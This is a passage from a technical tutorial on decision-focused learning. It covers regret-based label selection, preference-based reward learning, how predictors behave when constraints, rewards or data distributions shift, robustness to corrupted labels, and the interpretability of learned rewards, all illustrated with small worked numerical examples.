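Liu and colleagues measure regret in their analysis, so a mistake between near ties counts only for the loss it causes. But their buying rule considers only distance to a border, and Wan and colleagues criticize it for treating all cases near a border alike. With two routes and the same radius for every case, a rule that also considered the possible loss would rank the cases in the same order, because that loss falls as the predicted gap between the routes grows.

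The two rules can differ when some corners are further apart than others. Take routes A, B and C again, with a radius of 0.5. In the first case, B's predicted cost is 0.1 above A's and C's is much higher. In the second, C's predicted cost is 0.4 above A's and B's is much higher. The distances to degeneracy are 0.07 and 0.16, so the margin rule selects the first case. The possible losses are 0.61 and 0.82, so a rule that accounts for stakes would select the second. The rules can also differ when the analyst is less certain about some cases than others.

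Wan and colleagues consider measuring the largest regret from following one candidate model when another is right, which accounts for the stakes of the decision. The last column of the weather table shows this measure. They judge it computationally intractable because it requires solving the optimization problem for every candidate's prediction.

### Questions about rewards

In preference-based reward learning, the designer chooses which two trajectories a person compares. The standard method keeps a probability distribution over the reward's weights and picks the comparison expected to give the most information about them. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that some of this information is useless because many different weights lead to the same behaviour.

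The three plans from earlier have feature totals (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.4, 0.4) for C. Suppose the weights are equally likely to be (5, 1), (4, 1), (3, 2) or (2, 3), and the person answers without error. Plan A is best under the first three and plan B under the last. The designer can ask the person to compare A with B, or to compare A with a simulated trajectory that has totals (0, 2). The second question splits the four possibilities evenly and gives 1 bit of information, while the first gives only 0.81 bits, so the standard method asks the second. If the person prefers (0, 2), the weights could still be (3, 2) or (2, 3), and the best plan could be either A or B. Comparing A with B would always identify the best plan.

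Ellis and colleagues instead ask the question after which two rewards drawn from the updated distribution would agree most closely on average. An acquisition function is a formula that scores possible questions, and theirs is

```
score(Q) = Σ over answers q of   E[ P(q | Q, w) · P(q | Q, w′) · f(w, w′) ]  /  E[ P(q | Q, w) ]
```

Here w and w′ are independent draws from the current distribution, and f measures how well the two rewards agree. Because the formula uses only the current distribution, the algorithm doesn't have to draw new samples for every possible answer. If f is 1 when two rewards have the same best plan and 0 otherwise, comparing A with B scores 1 and the other question scores 0.75. Another choice of f gives the standard method. Setting f to minus the regret of planning with one reward when the other is true would make the score reflect how much worse the resulting plan is.

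In their experiments, Ellis and colleagues used three measures of agreement between two rewards: whether they predict the same answers to a set of questions, the EPIC distance between them, and how similarly they rank a list of trajectories. The questions or trajectories can come from the setting where the designer will use the reward, even if people answer questions about a different setting.

The experiments used random feature vectors, a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient, and Reddit comments. In the robot test, the algorithm learned where to hold the spoon from questions about one type of arm, but the reward was meant for another type. In the Reddit test, it learned from comments on a veterinary forum, but the reward was meant for a philosophy forum. The new method beat the standard one in all three tests, by up to 85 percent. Part of the advantage may come from using information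 about the target setting, which the standard method does not use.

A program simulated all the answers, and about 95 percent of them agreed with the true reward. In the Reddit test, the "true" reward was a random weighting of features such as readability and sentiment, so the results are little evidence of how people judge writing. Ellis and colleagues scored the learned rewards by the three measures of agreement but did not report the regret of a policy trained on those rewards.

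The method in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* looks for the two plausible rewards where mistaking one for the other would lose the most, with the loss weighted by how probable the two rewards are. It then asks the person to compare the best trajectory for each. In the example with four weights, the pair with the largest loss is (5, 1) and (2, 3). Planning with the wrong one loses 4 or 1, depending on which is correct, and the question is again A against B. Ellis and colleagues point out that the method needs a way to find the best trajectory for any reward, which may not be practical.

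Choosing one question at a time may be worse than planning the whole sequence. Ellis and colleagues prove that their method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible improvement if the objective satisfies a technical form of diminishing returns, but they acknowledge that common acquisition functions in this field do not. The score also measures only whether the plausible rewards agree with each other, so if the distribution excludes the true reward, the method can stop learning while its reward estimate is still wrong.

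### Comparisons as labels

In the methods of Liu and colleagues and of Wan and colleagues, each label gives the costs of all options in one case, possibly with noise. Both methods use these costs to calculate each model's loss and decide which models to discard. A label in the work of Ellis and colleagues records only which of two trajectories a person prefers, which isn't enough to calculate that loss. The bounds on regret, the number of labels and the stopping time therefore don't carry over to preference labels. An algorithm could instead discard the models that predict people's choices badly under the Bradley–Terry model, but a guarantee for it would first concern the accuracy of those predictions.

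Distance to degeneracy, or how far the reward can move before another policy becomes optimal, still makes sense for a learned reward when the agent knows the transition probabilities. But comparisons of whole trajectories cannot reveal potential shaping, so no confidence region with a finite radius is sure to contain the true reward. Shaping doesn't change the best policy or the distance to degeneracy, so the analyst can leave that part of the error out when measuring the radius.

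Ignoring the size of predictions is safe only if the agent simply maximizes the learned reward. If the agent also pays a penalty for moving away from a starting policy, doubling the learned reward has the same effect as doubling the optimization pressure λ. Predictions that differ only in size then lead to different behaviour, but the directional rule would not select labels to resolve the difference.

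A designer collecting comparisons can also choose how large a difference to show. With the earlier true weights of (1, 0.9), it takes about 1,600 comparisons to be fairly sure that plan A is better than plan B. Comparing ten repetitions of A with ten of B multiplies the difference in reward by ten. Under the same model, the person then prefers A 73 percent of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. However, people may find long trajectories harder to judge.

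## What decision-focused predictors lose in meaning and reuse

Regret ignores any error that leaves the decision unchanged, so training on regret alone does not favor the true route costs (2, 3) over the predictions (0.5, 6) or (12, 13). Suppose the driver can also take a train at a known cost of 4. A driver who believes (12, 13) takes the train and incurs a cost of 4 instead of 2, because the train's cost is on the real scale and the predictions are not.

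Some decision-focused losses produce estimates, but not always of the quantity they are supposed to predict. When costs are symmetrically distributed and the model is right, SPO+ recovers the true mean costs, whereas the Fenchel–Young loss reflects only how often each route is cheaper. The newsvendor in the earlier example would forecast demand of 18 on rainy days, when demand averages 16. That is a good amount to order but a poor estimate of how many customers will come.

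The measured loss of accuracy was modest in the ARMMAN trial but far larger in a simulation of chemotherapy by Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*. They fitted linear models that predict a patient's next state from the current state and the dose. The typical error in predicted drug concentration was 0.142 with maximum likelihood and 3.936 with decision-focused training, about 28 times as large. The decision-focused model also made the concentration depend on the time step and the size of the tumour, which the maximum-likelihood model correctly treated as having no effect.

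### When the options change

The three-plan example shows what happens when someone reuses such a predictor. The true weights are (1, 0.9), and the plans have feature totals (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.4, 0.4) for C. The table compares the accurate weights with the inaccurate weights that had no regret.

| Plans available | Regret with (0.95, 1) | Regret with (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.1 | 0 |
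| B and C | 0 | 0.14 |
| A, B, C and a new plan with totals (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.34 |

Once the company withdraws plan A, an agent using the weights (3, 0) chooses C, while one using the accurate weights chooses B and loses nothing. When A and the new plan are both available, the agent with the accurate weights chooses the new plan, which is the best, while the agent with (3, 0) still chooses A.

The bound on regret from the first section, prediction error times the distance between the chosen plan and the best one, explains the difference because it holds for any set of plans. The error of (0.95, 1) has length 0.11, so these weights always give small regret when the plans are close together. The error of (3, 0) has length 2.19, and still 0.9 after the best rescaling. Zero regret on one set of plans doesn't guarantee small regret on another.

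*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) tested on standard benchmark problems how well trained models work under new constraints. Each model was trained on costs of degree 8, where a linear model is badly wrong. The experiment then changed the constraints but kept the process that generates the costs. It moved the start and end points of the shortest-path problem to mirrored positions on the grid, cut the knapsack's capacity from 0.5 to 0.3, and allowed short selling in the portfolio problem. Existing decision-focused methods did much worse on the new routes, and the paper suggests that they had memorized good paths instead of learning the costs of the segments. If good routes rarely use a segment, its predicted cost only needs to be high enough to keep the planner away, and such a prediction is little help when routes start somewhere else.

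Squared error was the most robust loss on the shortest-path and portfolio problems, meaning its performance changed least, but this is easier for a method that starts with high regret. Among the decision-focused losses, the paper's own loss, PEAR, worsened least on all three problems.

### When the reward changes

A model of the environment can fail in the same way when the reward changes. The delivery van's true chance of a breakdown after a day on the rough road is 0.7. Predictions of 0.65 and 0.9 both lead the planner to take the smooth road, so neither has any regret. If the pay on the rough road rises from 3 to 3.5 a day, that road becomes the better choice, worth 21.5 in total against 20. A planner that predicts 0.65 switches roads, but one that predicts 0.9 stays on the smooth road and loses 1.5.

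Sharma and colleagues studied this problem with rewards that mix two objectives, such as shrinking a tumour and limiting side effects:

```
R_w = w·R₁ + (1 − w)·R₂
```

In the simplest test, an agent moves in two dimensions. Each step covers 1.5 units in the first dimension and 5 in the second, but the model has to use one number for both. The training reward depends only on the first dimension, so decision-focused training settles near 1.5. The reward is then changed so that the agent earns more as it moves along the second dimension, until it falls off a cliff at 13. The model predicts that eight steps are safe, but the third takes the agent over the edge. Maximum likelihood learns the average, 3.25, which is wrong for both dimensions. It transferred better than decision-focused training when the reward changed, though not well.

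Many models can do equally well on the training reward, so their remedy, robust decision-focused learning, looks for the one with the highest average return over a range of weights w, subject to a minimum return on the original reward. In the chemotherapy simulation, the training weight was 0.75 and the range ran from 0.5 to 1. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, plans from the robust model shrank the tumour by about 35 percent, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary decision-focused model. For patients who could tolerate more doses, plans from both models shrank it by about 50 percent. Even without the minimum-return constraint, the robust model kept 95 percent of the ordinary model's return on the original reward.

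Another experiment used records of 5,939 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure. Training rewarded good blood pressure and kidney function, and the later rewards gave more weight to oxygen levels and consciousness. As the weight shifted, the decision-focused model's estimated return fell sharply. The maximum-likelihood model's return changed less but was low throughout, and the robust model did best. These returns are importance-weighted estimates from past records, since nobody treated patients according to the models.

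The robust model has been shown to handle only anticipated changes in reward, because the tests drew the new rewards from the same range as the training. The theorem offered in its support is also weak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, it bounds the ordinary model's loss under a new reward by 90, although no policy can lose more than 10. Such a loose bound doesn't show that the ordinary model is worse than the robust one. The robust model can be reused for other rewards, but its error in predicting drug concentration is 12 times that of maximum likelihood, so a clinician still can't read its predictions as forecasts.

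### Which shifts in the data matter

Prices, traffic and patients change over time, but the usual measures of how much a distribution has changed don't account for the effect on decisions. Liu gives the example of raising one route's cost by 5 wherever it is already the more expensive route. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is large, but no driver should change route.

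Liu and Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport*, replace the distance that each case moves with the regret that the move causes (Mo Liu, who wrote the tutorial, is one of the two). Pair each old cost vector with a new one, and calculate the regret of planning with the old costs when the new ones are true. The average depends on the pairing, so they define two distances:

```
optimistic distance = lowest average regret over all pairings
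robust distance     = highest average regret over all pairings
```

Pairing the cases at random gives a value between the two. The table shows these measures for two shifts in the costs of two routes.

| Shift | Wasserstein distance | Optimistic | Random pairing | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the days cost (2, 3) and half (3, 2), and then every cost doubles | 3.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Every day moves from (2.4, 2.6) to (2.6, 2.4) | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

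The first shift is about 13 times as large as the second in Wasserstein distance. But if each day keeps its character as costs double, the first shift does no harm, while the second makes every old decision wrong.

The choice of pairing can greatly change regret estimates in real data. Liu and Liu used 5,875 measurements from 42 Parkinson's patients to study a choice among five weekly care plans, with costs built from two severity scores, age and a voice measurement. They chose plans from the measurements around day 50 and applied them around day 150. The average regret was 0.457 when they treated the two dates as independent, but 0.036, with a median of zero, when they followed each patient. The costs are constructed, so these figures don't measure health, but they show how comparing whole populations can exaggerate the need to replan.

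The error in estimating the optimistic distance from n samples shrinks like √(K/n), where K is the number of corners of the feasible set. This rate does not depend on the number of costs, whereas the Wasserstein distance becomes very hard to estimate when there are many costs. But K can be large. On the 10-by-10 grid, K is 48,620, the number of routes, so making √(K/n) as small as 0.1 takes about 4.9 million samples.

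The distance also depends on which plans are feasible. If people's weights change from (1, 0.9) to (1, 0.5), plan A stays the best of the three plans, so the distance is zero. Without plan A, the same change makes C better than B, and the distance is 0.1.

*Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) finds that the shifts that most reduce accuracy can differ from those that most harm the allocation of scarce resources. A stress test based on accuracy can therefore miss the shifts that harm decisions most. *3D-Learning* (2026) trains against the most harmful shifts that a generative model can produce within a set distance of the training data. Within that method, decision-focused training improved decisions by 6.1 percent on average over squared error, but it did slightly worse on some data sets.

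### Corrupted labels

Robustness to bad records depends on which loss replaces regret. Suppose route 1 always costs 2 and route 2 always costs 3, and someone alters 10 percent of the records so that route 1 appears to cost 13. Route 1's average recorded cost rises to 3.1, so a model trained on squared error and a model that minimizes regret exactly both switch to route 2. SPO+ still favours route 1, and would until the attacker had altered half the records. If the costs of 13 were real delays, SPO+ would be wrong to favour route 1, which is the weakness with skewed costs described earlier.

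The survey by Mandi and colleagues cites work by Kinsey and colleagues in which attacks that poisoned the training data succeeded against decision-focused models. It also cites bounds by Johnson-Yu and colleagues on the regret that label noise can cause. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) tested ten methods against two kinds of attack. It hypothesizes that the robust methods are those that find the best decisions without moving far from the true labels.

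### Keeping a predictor reusable

The simplest remedy is to add squared error to the training loss. Besides affecting sample efficiency, the added term favors the most accurate prediction among those with equal regret. In the earlier experiments by Tang and Khalil and by Amad and van der Schaar, mixed losses gave good decisions and kept most of the predictive accuracy. Neither experiment changed the reward, and Tang and Khalil also kept the same constraints, so there is better evidence that mixed losses give believable forecasts than that they make predictors reusable.

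Training over several feasible sets makes a predictor easier to reuse. In the three-plan example, choosing correctly among A, B and C only requires the first weight to be positive and at least as large as the second. Choosing correctly between B and C also requires the second to be at least two thirds of the first. Together, these conditions restrict the ratio of the second weight to the first to between 0.67 and 1, which includes the true 0.9 and excludes (3, 0). Each further set of plans can narrow the range, and weights that choose correctly from every possible set must equal the true ones up to scale. A predictor that has to serve many tasks therefore ends up close to an accurate one, so a designer who expects many tasks could reasonably start by training for accuracy. The robust method of Sharma and colleagues does the equivalent for rewards, but it has to plan separately for every reward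 in the range at each training step.

A third approach trains an ordinary forecast but gives more weight to examples that matter for decisions, as the Sierra Leone system did. The forecast is still in units that a pharmacist can read, but it remains an unbiased average only if the weights depend solely on what the model knows beforehand. Suppose demand is 5 or 15 packs with equal probability, a clinic receives 10, and days when it runs short count double. The weighted average is then 11.7 packs instead of 10. Planners who use the forecast for something else, such as staffing, need to know about that bias.

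Retraining for each task avoids the problem if the original records still exist, because a new feasible set then requires only new solver runs. Sharma and colleagues retrained a model for each new reward as a benchmark for the best achievable result, but this required the true dynamics, which a hospital would not have. The continual updating in *Online Decision-Focused Learning* beat online versions of squared-error and SPO training in simulations of both stable and changing environments.

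### When people read the numbers

If the task is fixed and nobody reads the forecast, the loss of meaning may not matter. A warehouse that plans the same routes every night doesn't need travel times on the right scale. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee meaningful numbers either. When the model class is wrong, the least-squares forecast can be badly off, like the line that predicted a cost of −1 for a route that cost 0. In Amad and van der Schaar's example of two simulated diabetes patients, the more accurate simulation ranks an adaptive insulin plan below fixed high and low doses, while the less accurate one correctly ranks it first.

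Even in a fixed task, though, a meaningful forecast helps people find faults. A driver who is told 2.5 and takes 3 learns something about the model, but a driver who is told 25 does not. The operator can still track average costs, but can't tell from a rise whether the forecasts or the world changed.

The difficulty is greater when people are meant to inspect the learned reward. Suppose the two features in the three-plan example are parcels delivered and energy saved. Someone who reads the weights (3, 0) would wrongly conclude that the customer doesn't care about energy, even though the agent picks the right plan. With the weights (0.95, 1), the same reader would get a nearly correct picture of the customer's priorities but approve an agent that picks the wrong plan. Reading the weights tests whether the reward describes what people want, while regret tests whether it leads to the right plan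 among those available, so a reward can pass either test and fail the other.

Sharma and colleagues recommend simple models partly so that clinicians can spot associations that make no sense. But their decision-focused and robust models contain false associations that training introduced because they improve the plans. The robust model, for instance, overestimates the drug concentration late in treatment, which makes the planner hold back doses. A clinician who corrected that coefficient would make the model more accurate but might make the treatment worse, and the table of coefficients doesn't show whether a distortion is useful or a mistake. If people need to inspect a reward, adding an accuracy term to its training is therefore worth some regret. Inspectors can also check which plans the reward ranks highest in sets it was not trained on, as the choice between B and C reveals the error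 in (3, 0).
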